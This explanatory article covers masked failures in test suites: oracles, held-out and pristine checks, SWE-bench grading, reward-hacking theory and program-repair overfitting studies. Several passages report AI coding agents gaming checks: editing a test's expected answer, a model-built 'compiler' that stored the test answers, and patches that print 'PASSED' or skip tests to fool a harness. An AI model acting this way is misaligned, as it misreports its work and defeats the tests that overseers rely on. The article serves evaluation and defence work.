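# Masked failures in automated test suites: when visible tests pass and a separate check fails

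## How visible tests and a separate check can disagree

A masked failure is a fault in a program that passes every test its author could run, so only a separate check reveals it. The author may be a person, but is increasingly an agent, an AI model that works in steps, reading and editing files and running commands. Agents now produce more code than developers can review. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench*, a set of large programming tasks for agents, that this leaves automated tests as the only place where people still oversee the work. If a faulty program can pass all of those tests, people have less oversight than they appear to have.

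One or more tests in the separate check can fail even when the program is correct, because their expected answers may be mistaken or out of date. When the visible tests pass and the separate check fails, the fault may therefore be in the program, the visible tests, or the check.

### Tests, oracles and answer keys

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, usually in a line of code called an assertion. For example, suppose a function `is_leap` takes a year and returns true if that year has a 29 February. A test for it might read `assert is_leap(2024) == True`. If the function returns false, the assertion raises an error and the test fails. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for writing tests, counts a test as failed if running it throws an error and as passed otherwise. Under this rule, a test that calls `is_leap(2024)` and asserts nothing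 will pass whatever the function returns, as long as the function does not crash.

Coding agents write many tests that check little or nothing. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files that five coding agents had submitted to public projects, and found weak signs of checking, or none, in 80.2% of them. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a change to an existing test file can lack assertions while the rest of the file has plenty. The classification rules also treat a bare true-or-false assertion as weak, so `assert is_leap(2024)` would count as weak even though it is a good test of a yes-or-no function. In newly created test files, where the whole file is visible, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

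A test suite is a collection of tests that run together, and the visible suite is the one the author can run while working. An oracle is whatever decides if a program's behaviour is right. It can be an assertion, a list of expected outputs, a second program whose output serves as the standard, or a human judge. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle D as a function that accepts or rejects a run of the program, and compare it with an imaginary oracle G, the "ground truth", which is always right. D is sound if every run it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts every correct run (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). They hold that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

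An unsound oracle can give a false green, which is a pass for wrong code, and an incomplete oracle can give a false red, which is a fail for correct code. Testers also call these a "miss" and a "false alarm", the terms used in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. The definitions of soundness and completeness concern single runs, so they don't carry over directly to whole suites. Even if every assertion in a suite is sound, the suite can pass a wrong program because no test uses an input on which the program goes wrong.

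The answer key is what someone grades the work against. It can consist of expected outputs, assertions, or a reference solution, which is a solution supplied with the task and taken as correct. People usually produce a long key by running a trusted program, often an earlier version of the same software, and recording its output rather than working out the answers by hand. This takes little effort, but it copies any errors in that program's output into the key. A key that starts out correct can also become outdated if the specification, the software or the environment changes and nobody updates the answers.

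### Why evaluators keep tests back

An author who can run the tests can keep changing the program until they pass. This is normal and legitimate, but the more the author relies on the tests to guide these changes, the less a pass shows about how the program handles other inputs. Test overfitting occurs when code fits the tests its author saw but does not generalize to other inputs. Reward hacking is a broader term for scoring well on a measure in ways that don't achieve what it was meant to capture.

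Evaluators can write held-out tests, which cover the same task but are hidden from the author and run only after the work is finished. These expose code that works only on the visible inputs. Evaluators can also use a pristine check, which runs the tests from an untouched copy in a fresh environment that the author could not change. This exposes deliberate or accidental tampering with the tests or the machine they ran on, even if the check only reruns the visible tests. The software that sets up a task, runs the tests and records the score is called a harness, and many harnesses do both.

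Where both suites report a pass rate, subtraction gives a simple measure of disagreement, and it is the one that Zhao and colleagues use:

gap = pass rate on the visible suite − pass rate on the held-out tests

### A leap-year function, right and wrong

The leap year rule is short enough to serve as a ground truth. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is a century year not divisible by 400. So 2000 and 2400 are leap years, while 1900 and 2100 are not.

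Suppose a leap-year function consists of `return year % 4 == 0`, which is true whenever the year is divisible by 4. It passes all four visible tests, for 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The test for 2000 covers a century year but misses the error, because the short rule and the full rule agree on 2000. The held-out tests cover 1900, 2100, 2004, 2019, 2400 and 2022. The function fails for 1900 and 2100, so it passes 4 of 6. The gap between the two pass rates is 4/4 − 4/6, or about 0.33. The gap distinguishes this function from one that follows the full rule, which passes every test and has a gap of zero.

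The evaluator could also build the held-out key by copying answers from old software such as Excel. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that the early spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 counted 1900 as a leap year and that Excel adopted the error to stay compatible. Microsoft has not corrected it because doing so would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. Excel treats 2100 correctly, so the copied key has exactly one wrong answer, the one for 1900.

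| Held-out year | Correct key | Key copied from old software | "Divisible by 4" function | Correct function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | no | **yes** | yes | no |
| 2100 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2004 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2019 | no | no | no | no |
| 2400 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2022 | no | no | no | no |
| Score against the correct key | | | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Score against the copied key | | | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

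Both functions now score 5 of 6 with a gap of 0.17, so the gap no longer distinguishes them. The key's wrong answer for 1900 took a point from the correct function and gave one to the wrong function. The individual failures still distinguish them, because a calendar shows that the key is wrong about 1900, where the correct function fails, and that the other function is wrong about 2100, where it fails. A third function that followed the full rule but included Excel's exception for 1900 would score 6 of 6, higher than the correct function.

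"Wrong" here means wrong by the specification. If the task were to reproduce Excel's date numbering, "yes" would be the required answer for 1900 and the copied key would be correct.

### The four outcomes

Two checks, each green or red, give four combinations.

| | Separate check green | Separate check red |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible suite green** | The program is right, or both checks miss the same fault | A masked failure if the program is wrong; a false red if it is right |
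| **Visible suite red** | The visible tests are outdated or failed for some outside reason, or the separate check is too weak to expose a real fault | An open failure, which the author could already see; less often, a right program that meets two bad checks |

Any of the four outcomes can mislead. With the copied key, the function that imitates Excel's error passes both the visible tests and the separate check. If the visible suite contained the old answer for 1900 and the held-out key did not, the correct function would fail the visible tests and pass the held-out ones, which would put it in the bottom left with a negative gap. Masked failures occur in the top right, where the visible tests pass and the separate check fails. A result there is a masked failure only if the fault is real and the separate check that reveals it is sound on that point.

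Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and take a positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. They defend this reading on the grounds that the held-out tests add no requirement that the specification lacks, and that a reference solution passes both suites. This reasonably answers the objection that the held-out tests introduce new requirements, but it does not establish why the code failed. The gap would be 0.33 even if whoever wrote `year % 4 == 0` had never heard of the century rule.

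### What puts a red check behind a green suite

The most common explanation is that the visible tests are too weak to expose the fault, which makes it a masked failure. The four visible years, for example, include no century year that breaks the short rule. Adding 1900 would have exposed the fault, though no finite list of years rules out every wrong function.

A program can also pass the visible tests by storing their answers. If `is_leap` stored the answers for 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024 and returned false for any other year, it would pass the visible suite but score 4 of 6 against the correct held-out key. Its gap would be 0.33, the same as that of the "divisible by 4" function, although it would fail at 2004 and 2400 instead of at 1900 and 2100. An honest mistake and a lookup table can therefore produce the same gap. Zhao and colleagues found a masked failure of this kind in a 2,900-line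 "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a stored table.

A solution memorised from published code tends to pass the held-out tests as well as the visible ones, so no gap appears between them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes models that had seen benchmark tasks and their reference solutions in training and could reproduce some of them.

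The pristine check exists to catch altered tests. Suppose the visible suite did include a test that 1900 is not a leap year. The "divisible by 4" function fails it, and an agent with permission to edit the test files changes the expected answer to "yes". The visible suite now passes, but a run from the untouched copy restores the original test, which fails. This is a masked failure, provided the original test was right. Sometimes an agent edits a test because it is out of date, and the pristine check then restores the outdated answer and wrongly fails good code.

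The answer key in the visible tests may be outdated from the start. If an author trusts the spreadsheet's answer for 1900 in the visible suite, they will add an exception to match it, and the program will then fail held-out tests that use the correct answer for 1900. The program is wrong according to the specification, so this counts as a masked failure, even though the author did what the tests required and whoever maintained the tests is to blame.

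Differences in environment are harder to classify. In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder, so the expression `year / 4 * 4 == year` is true only for multiples of 4. In Python 3 it is true for every year. The same function, if it uses this expression, can therefore pass on the author's machine and fail on the grader's. If the specification called for Python 3, the function has a real fault that the author's setup masked. If it called for Python 2, the grader's setup is wrong and the failure is spurious. OpenAI lists the operating system and the Python version among the reasons that tests in the original SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of repairs to real software, could fail spuriously.

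The remaining case is a wrong or outdated held-out key. It gives a false red whenever it rejects correct code, as happens with the correct function's answer for 1900. Tests that require a detail missing from the specification, such as the name of a helper function, also cause false reds. Audits have found both defects in well-known benchmarks.

These causes can occur together in one suite. The copied key is wrong about 1900 but right about 2100, so the "divisible by 4" function correctly fails the 2100 test even though the key is stale. An evaluator who found the error about 1900 and dismissed the whole red result would miss a real fault. The labels "masked failure" and "false red" apply to individual failing tests, and one program can have both kinds.

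### How SWE-bench-style tasks are graded

Much of the research on coding agents relies on SWE-bench or on benchmarks modeled on it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 2,294 tasks drawn from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) and a developer's pull request (a set of proposed changes) that resolved it. The researchers split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a reference solution, or gold patch, which contains the remaining changes. A model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the pull request, and must write its own patch.

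Jimenez and colleagues chose which tests to count by running the tests in the affected files before and after applying the gold patch. Tests that went from failing to passing became the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the issue is fixed. Tests that passed both times became the pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and about 60% have only one. The median task also has 51 further tests that check for regressions.

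Grading follows a fixed sequence:

1. The harness restores the original code and installs it in a prepared environment.
2. It applies the test patch, then the model's patch.
3. It runs the tests and reads each result from the log.
4. It marks the task as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as failed.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which used the official grading service, gives no partial credit and treats an incomplete fix, a fix that breaks something else and the absence of any valid patch as the same result. The method combines held-out tests with a pristine check. An agent with a command line can run any tests that came with the original code, which act as its visible suite, but it does not receive the test patch.

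Keeping the check pristine takes more care than the four steps suggest, because the model's code runs in the same place as the tests. The current harness, whose code appears in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, creates a new container (an isolated environment with its own files and installed software) for each task. Comments in the code describe ways a patch could still get a false green. The patch could print lines reading "PASSED", so the harness compares the log with the exit status of the test command and rejects a run that ended in an error but reported no failed test. The patch could also cause the fail-to-pass tests to be skipped, so the harness counts any that are skipped as failed. The harness lists likely infrastructure failures separately, which helps anyone looking for false reds, but those tasks still count as unsolved.

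The leap-year function fits this format. Let the original code be `year % 4 == 0` and let the issue complain that 2100 counts as a leap year. With the correct key, 1900 and 2100 are the fail-to-pass tests and the other four held-out years are regression tests. A patch that excludes every century year repairs both of the failing years but breaks 2400, and the harness records the task as unsolved. (It breaks the visible test for 2000 as well, so an author who reran the suite would have had a warning.)

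Suppose instead that the gold patch imitates Excel by treating 1900 as a leap year, and that the key agrees with it. The gold patch then passes all six tests. Running the tests before and after the patch doesn't reveal the error, because this only checks that the solution and the tests agree. The year 2100 is now the only fail-to-pass test. The 1900 test, which expects the wrong answer, has become a regression test because the original code also called 1900 a leap year. A developer who submits the correct rule fixes 2100 but fails the 1900 test, and so gets no credit for the task.

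## What a passing suite can prove in theory

A passing test shows that what the program did on one input met the test oracle's criteria. This can mislead if the person who wrote the test didn't know the right answer, or if the program contains a fault that had no effect on anything the test checked.

### The oracle problem

A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but the tester also needs to know what the output should be for each one. Testers call this the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work in 1978, and observe that nearly four decades of progress in generating inputs has not solved the problem of determining the expected outputs. They sort the remedies into four groups. A tester can write a formal specification, derive the expected outputs from another source (such as an earlier version of the software), rely on rules that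 hold for almost any program (such as that it should not crash), or ask a person.

Many of these remedies check only part of the behaviour. Leap years repeat every 400 years, so a tester who had forgotten the rule could still check that `is_leap(y)` equals `is_leap(y + 400)` for a million random years. This is a metamorphic test, which checks a known relation between outputs instead of comparing each output with a known correct answer. The faulty function `year % 4 == 0` would pass every time, because 400 is a multiple of 4.

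Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) write in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* that oracles in practice are "rarely sound". This is usually because an oracle compares only some of the outputs and misses faults in the others. Oracles can also be too strict. In one of their examples, the oracle expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though that is precise enough for the application. They conclude that comparing ways of choosing tests means little unless the oracle stays the same.

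### Four links between a fault and a red test

A fault can stay hidden even with a good oracle. Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, gives three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail. Execution must reach the fault, the fault must make the program's internal state incorrect, and the incorrect state must lead to incorrect output. For a test to fail, the tester must also look at the part of the output that is wrong, a fourth condition that George Mason University's *Model-Driven Test Design* calls revealability.

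A short calendar function can break the chain at each link:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month in (1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12):
        return 31
    leap = year % 4 == 0          # the fault
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
        return 30
    return 29 if leap else 28
```

| Test | Faulty line runs | `leap` is wrong | Output is wrong | Assertion catches it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
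| January 1900 has 31 days | no | – | – | – | green |
| February 2023 has 28 days | yes | no | – | – | green |
| June 1900 has 30 days | yes | yes | no | – | green |
| February 1900 has between 28 and 31 days | yes | yes | yes | no | green |
| February 1900 has 28 days | yes | yes | yes | yes | **red** |

The four green tests together run every line and take every branch, so a tool that measures code coverage would report 100%.

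Voas's examples show where faults are most likely to stay hidden. Almost any fault in a line that rarely runs can go unnoticed. If a program computes `x mod 10000000` and `x` is nearly always below 100, many wrong constants would give the same result. If it outputs `x*y` and `y` is almost always zero, a wrong `x` rarely changes the output. *PIE* (1992) describes how to estimate the probability of each of the three steps by running the program. The probabilities multiply along the chain. For example, if a test had an even chance of completing each of the four links after completing the earlier ones, it would expose the fault about 6% of the time.

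How to fix a test that misses a fault depends on where detection fails. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, removed the entire bodies of methods in 15 Java projects and studied 312 cases where the tests ran the emptied method but did not detect the change. In 63% of them, the program's state was corrupted, but either the corruption did not propagate to where the test could observe it or no assertion checked for it. In one example, a set counts its own changes. The test adds an item and checks only the set's size, so it still passes when the counter stops working. One more assertion would fix that. When the state is never corrupted, extra assertions don't help and the test needs a different input. The 63% is probably too high for ordinary bugs, since deleting a method's whole body is a cruder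 change than a wrong constant.

*Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017) compared twelve oracle strategies on the same inputs and found that checking part of the program's state revealed nearly as many failures as checking all of it. Checking only for exceptions was ineffective. Coding agents often write tests without assertions, which check only for exceptions.

### Does overfitting follow from undecidability?

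Automated program repair uses software to generate patches for faulty programs, often with a test suite as the only statement of what the program should do. Researchers usually blame overfitted patches on weak suites, but Al-Bataineh (2026) argues in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* that the deeper cause is undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Whether a program eventually stops is one such question, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

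A patch is plausible if it passes every test in the suite, and correct if it meets the specification on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets the specification. Running a finite test suite is an algorithm, so it can't accept exactly the correct patches, and some plausible patches may be wrong.

Al-Bataineh illustrates this with a program that returns 0 for negative numbers when it should reject them. For positive numbers, it runs a loop that halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The suite's two tests require 4 to give 1 and −5 to give 0. The second test requires the faulty behaviour, so nothing in the suite would lead a repair tool to change it. An automatic termination prover returned "unknown" for the loop.

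The conclusion is right, but undecidability explains less of it than the title suggests. When tests are the only specification, many different functions pass all of them, and the tests can't identify the intended one, even where every question is decidable. For example, `year % 4 == 0` has no loop, and a computer could run it on every year from 1 to 9999 in an instant, but someone would still have to supply 9,999 correct answers. Al-Bataineh lists finite input domains and loop-free code among the cases where repair tools can eliminate overfitting, but this holds only if a full specification is available. Undecidability matters once such a specification exists and someone wants an automatic check that works for any patch. Even then, it limits only the worst case, and a particular patch may be easy to verify. Al-Bataineh doesn't claim that overfitting can't be reduced, and proposes that tools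 report how much of the input domain they have left unverified.

### The case for proofs, and the reply

If no finite suite can cover every input, an evaluator could demand a proof. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues want benchmarks to require a formal specification for each task and a machine-checkable proof that the submitted code meets it on every input. Such a proof may be hard to find, but this approach avoids the undecidability result because the checker only has to verify one proof about one program, not decide correctness for programs in general. They cite the binary search in Java's standard library, which for nearly a decade computed a midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`. The sum overflowed on very large arrays, and no test used an array that large.

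They also wrote specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, for six SWE-bench bugs that the projects' own tests had let through. One bug concerns derangements, reorderings that leave no item in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original one, so for the list [1, 0] it accepted [1, 0] itself. The specification rules out this error for every list. The six were chosen for clarity from about twenty attempts, so they show that the method can work on real bugs but not how often it would.

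Their larger experiment is weaker evidence against tests than it first appears, because it measured how often a model could prove its code correct. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 142 programs that passed the tests. It could prove only 29 of them correct, but it found no counterexample for the other 113, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of those are probably correct. Models' ability to write proofs has also improved quickly, and by September 2026 Anthropic had announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

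The main reply is that a checked proof establishes correctness only relative to the formal contract and its assumptions (*Beyond Type-checking*, 2026). For example, code that rejected every reordering would satisfy the derangement specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a worse case, a model-written specification for a function that swaps the case of letters. For a lowercase input, the specification requires only that the result be some capital letter, so code that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. The verifier accepts this specification, and it also accepts `ensures true`, which requires nothing.

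How common this is depends on what one counts. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports that the verifier for Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, accepted 99.1% of one system's solutions to a set of short programming problems. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a predicate or function that the specification defined. A sound condition written in another form might fail this structural test, so the figure doesn't mean that 98% of the proofs were empty. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined model-written specifications that let incorrect programs through. In more than half of these cases, the incorrect program had misled the model into writing a specification that repeated the program's mistake, rather than one that was merely too weak. For GPT-5.5 the share was 82%.

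Amrollahi and colleagues answer that people can review a specification more easily than a test suite, because it states the intended property outright. That seems right for a one-line rule about derangements, but less obviously so for a large application. The proof also doesn't cover software outside its scope. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how testing a verified compression library with generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. jmason.ie (2026), quoting the post, reports that 105 million executions produced no memory fault in the application code. The checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made it show a bogus short proof of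 the theorem as checked.

### Goodhart's law and proxies

Tests and specifications are both proxies for what people want, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised part of this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. For an agent in a fixed environment, they call a proxy reward and the true reward "hackable" if some change in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, every pair is hackable unless one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. The result depends on the size of that set, since any finite set of policies has some non-trivial unhackable pair. The theorem also shows only that a harmful change exists,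 not whether training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if maximising it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

When an agent's output is random, a test suite can rank it below a worse agent, even if the suite passes every correct program. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and has a true value of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Between any two single programs, the worse one never scores higher, though they may tie. But suppose one agent writes a correct program half the time and an obviously broken one otherwise, so its average score and average true value are both 0.5. A second agent that always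 submits a lookup table of the expected answers has a score of 1 and a true value of 0, so anyone who selects agents by pass rate will choose it over the first.

### How much n passing tests are worth

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, and an evaluator draws n test inputs independently from the same distribution. The probability that the program passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Amrollahi and colleagues use this formula to show how easily tests miss rare bugs. In their example, a faulty program with p = 0.0001 passes 1,000 tests about 90% of the time.

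The same formula gives an upper bound on p when every test has passed. Set the probability to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 93 passing tests, the bound is about 3%. If the true failure rate were any higher, all 93 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. With only six tests, the approximation is poor, and the exact bound is 39%.

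A guarantee that the failure rate is below 3% is weaker than it sounds. The leap-year test `year % 4 == 0` is wrong for 3 years in every 400, or 0.75%, so 93 randomly chosen years would miss the fault about half the time. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 400 random years, but a tester who knows the century rule can find it with one well-chosen year.

That tester has also given up the assumption behind the formula, because 1900 was not a random choice. Real suites break the assumption in several ways, mostly in the direction that makes the bound too optimistic:

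- Tests come in clusters. If 93 tests amount to 10 groups of near-duplicates, they are worth about 10 independent tests, and the bound rises to 26%.
- The same person or model may write the code and the tests, and carry one misunderstanding into both.
- All the tests may share an oracle that ignores part of the output. The bound then covers only the failures that the assertions can catch.
- Someone may have used the tests to choose the program. Take 100 independent candidate patches that each fail on 5% of inputs. Any one of them has less than a 1% chance of passing 93 random tests, but the chance that at least one passes is about 57%.

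Carefully chosen tests, such as the one for 1900, may make a passing suite much better evidence than 3/n implies, but the formula doesn't measure how much better.

### How much a red check is worth

The reverse calculation starts from a failed check and uses Bayes' rule. Let w be the share of visible-green programs that are wrong, c the share of wrong programs that the separate check catches, and f the share of right programs that it fails by mistake. Then:

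P(wrong | red) = cw / (cw + f(1 − w))

The inputs below are hypothetical. Suppose 1,000 programs have passed the visible suite, 20% of them are wrong, and the check catches 90% of the wrong ones. The table compares the results at two false-red rates.

| | 30% false reds | 2% false reds |
|---|---|---|
| Reds among the 200 wrong programs | 180 | 180 |
| Reds among the 800 right programs | 240 | 16 |
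| All reds | 420 | 196 |
| Share of reds that are real failures | **43%** | **92%** |
| Share of greens that are right | 96.6% | 97.5% |

In the first column, most red results are wrong, even though the check catches nine faults in ten. The false-red rate has little effect on how far a green result can be trusted, so an evaluator who looks only at programs that passed won't notice the problem.

Red results become less trustworthy as programs improve. If only 5% of the programs that pass the visible tests are wrong, the share of red results that come from wrong programs falls from 92% to 70% with the good key, and from 43% to 14% with the bad one. A benchmark whose key was tolerable for weak agents can therefore be misleading for strong ones.

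An evaluator can estimate c by planting known faults, and f by auditing the answer key against solutions known to be right. Running the same check again on the 420 programs that failed adds nothing, because the 240 right ones will fail again on the same mistakes in the answer key. A second check with the same error rates but independent errors would help, because 69% of the programs that failed both would be wrong.

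## Program repair experiments with two independent test suites

Until about 2015, most evaluations of automated program repair used the same test suite to find a patch and to show that it worked. Any patch that passed counted as a repair, so the results didn't show how many repairs were wrong. In 2015, one study tested patches on a second suite, and another reran and read patches that earlier researchers had reported as successes.

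### How GenProg searched for a patch

GenProg, a widely studied repair tool for C programs, needs only the source code and a test suite with at least one failing test. The failing tests expose the bug, and the passing tests stand for the behaviour to keep. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe the search in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012):

1. GenProg picks places to edit. It strongly favours statements that only the failing tests run.
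2. It makes random patches, each of which deletes a statement, or inserts or substitutes one copied from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It scores each patch by the tests it passes, with the originally failing tests counting double.
4. It recombines and mutates the better patches until one passes every test or the time runs out.

GenProg stops searching when it finds a patch that passes all the supplied tests, and Le Goues and colleagues used the same criterion to count a defect as repaired. They tried GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code, and reported that it repaired 55, at an average cost of $7.32 each.

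### Repairing on one suite and grading on another

Smith, Barr and colleagues separated the two roles in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs from students in an introductory C course. One finds the median of three numbers. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long, so a few tests can cover each specification fairly well.

Each program came with two test suites, each containing six to ten tests. The instructor wrote the black-box tests from the assignment text, dividing the possible inputs into groups and choosing one from each. The white-box tests came mostly from KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's branches and generates inputs to exercise them. Together, the white-box tests cover every branch of the instructor's solution. The two suites' inputs are independent, but their expected outputs are less so, because the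 course's grading system compared black-box results with the same instructor's solution that KLEE analysed. A mistake in that solution could therefore go undetected by both suites.

In the main experiment, the repair tools searched for patches that passed the black-box tests and had no access to the white-box ones. Smith and colleagues ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries single random edits, many times on 778 buggy programs, using different random seeds. They also ran AE, which always produces the same patch for the same program.

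| Tool | Buggy programs patched | Held-out tests passed (median patch) | Held-out tests passed (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 59.9% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 57.1% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| AE | 35.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

Every patch passed all the tests the tool had used, so the median GenProg patch had a gap of 0.25. The exact figures differ in an earlier technical report by Smith and colleagues, which used a 956-bug version of the dataset and gave medians of 83.3% for GenProg and 67% for TrpAutoRepair. Both versions show substantial overfitting.

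Some held-out failures may be old faults that the tool left alone, so a low held-out score doesn't prove that a patch did damage. Smith and colleagues therefore compared each program's held-out score before and after repair. They concluded that when a program already passed most of its visible tests, both tools were more likely to make it worse than better. A patch can improve such a program only a little, but it can break a lot of working behaviour.

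The evidence for this is clearer for TrpAutoRepair, which did more harm to programs that were better to begin with. GenProg showed a slight trend the other way, breaking more than it fixed in programs that started below 75% on the visible tests and making little net difference above that. None of the relationships was strong.

Patches passed fewer held-out tests on average when Smith and colleagues gave the tools only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the black-box suite rather than all of it. A quarter of these suites is only two or three tests, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of adding tests to a suite of hundreds.

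The source of the tests mattered more. When the researchers swapped the suites, using the white-box tests to guide the repair tools and the instructor's black-box tests to evaluate the patches, the patches did much worse, even though the white-box suite covers every branch of a correct solution. Because the swap also changed the evaluation tests, part of the drop may come from the black-box tests being harder to pass, but either way, the instructor's suite was stronger.

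### One bug, two patches

In one example, a student's median function failed one test in each suite because it did not handle the case where the first number is the largest and the third is the median. Using the white-box tests, GenProg produced two different patches from two random starts.

| | White-box tests (visible) | Black-box tests (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's function | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
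| First patch | 6 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Second patch | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |

After a few other checks, the first patch returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one white-box test meets this condition. Its inputs are 2, 0 and 1, and the third number happens to be the right answer. On the held-out inputs 6, 2 and 8, the patched function returns 8, while the student's original correctly returned 6.

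The second patch returns the third number only after ruling out the other two. It keeps the student's equality checks, which return a number as soon as it equals one of the others. Those checks are correct, because if two of three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median. The patch therefore works for every input. Smith and colleagues call it reasonable but describe the equality checks as incorrect. The visible test results are the same for both patches.

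### Students and attempted remedies

The students had worked under similar conditions. The course's grading system showed them how many black-box tests each submission passed but not the tests themselves, and they could resubmit until the deadline. Their final versions often failed white-box tests too. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' held-out scores and those of either tool. Their technical report had put GenProg ahead by a negligible margin. These data suggest that beginners who work towards a test score also overfit, but don't establish whether they do better or worse than the tools.

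Two methods meant to help patches pass held-out tests had little effect. GenProg trims each patch to the smallest edit that still passes the tests guiding the repair, on the theory that a smaller change has less room for special cases, but untrimmed patches did no worse on held-out tests. The researchers also combined several patches for the same bug and used the most common output. This did not significantly improve GenProg's results, and it improved TrpAutoRepair's negligibly, only when the weaker white-box suite had guided the repair.

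### Reported repairs that failed their own tests

Smith and colleagues could assume that a reported patch passed its visible suite. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that this assumption was mostly false for the 105 larger defects. They applied the published patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the inputs in the original suites and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

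Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible only if it gives the right output for every input in the suite, whatever the harness reported. This gives three levels of success (accepted, plausible and correct), where the original results had one. The table counts defects with at least one patch at each level. RSRepair is another name for TrpAutoRepair, and Qi and colleagues built the Kali tool.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
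|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the drop from "reported" to "plausible" came from two programs. One was the interpreter for the PHP language, whose test script is written in PHP. The harness ran that script with the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could change the behaviour of the script testing it. The harness also checked only part of the exit code (the number a program returns when it ends), and that part was zero when the script crashed with a memory error. A patch that caused such a crash therefore passed. Of 196 reported PHP patches, 29 were plausible.

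The other program was libtiff, a library for image files. In 73 of its 78 tests, the script checked only that the program had exited normally and did not check the image. These scripts apparently came from libtiff's own developers. Because of them, GenProg accepted 137 implausible patches out of 155.

Of GenProg's 414 reported patches, 304 failed when rerun under corrected conditions on inputs from the suite they had supposedly passed, although nobody had changed the patches or added inputs. This is an early and large case of a rerun overturning passing results.

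The figure of 2 correct repairs in 105 comes from patches that GenProg had already produced. Qi and colleagues then fixed the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it produced none. To explain why the stronger tests did not lead to correct repairs, Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg's possible edits seldom included a correct patch, or that its search was too inefficient to find one. Most defects had only one failing test, so a partial fix scored no better than the original program.

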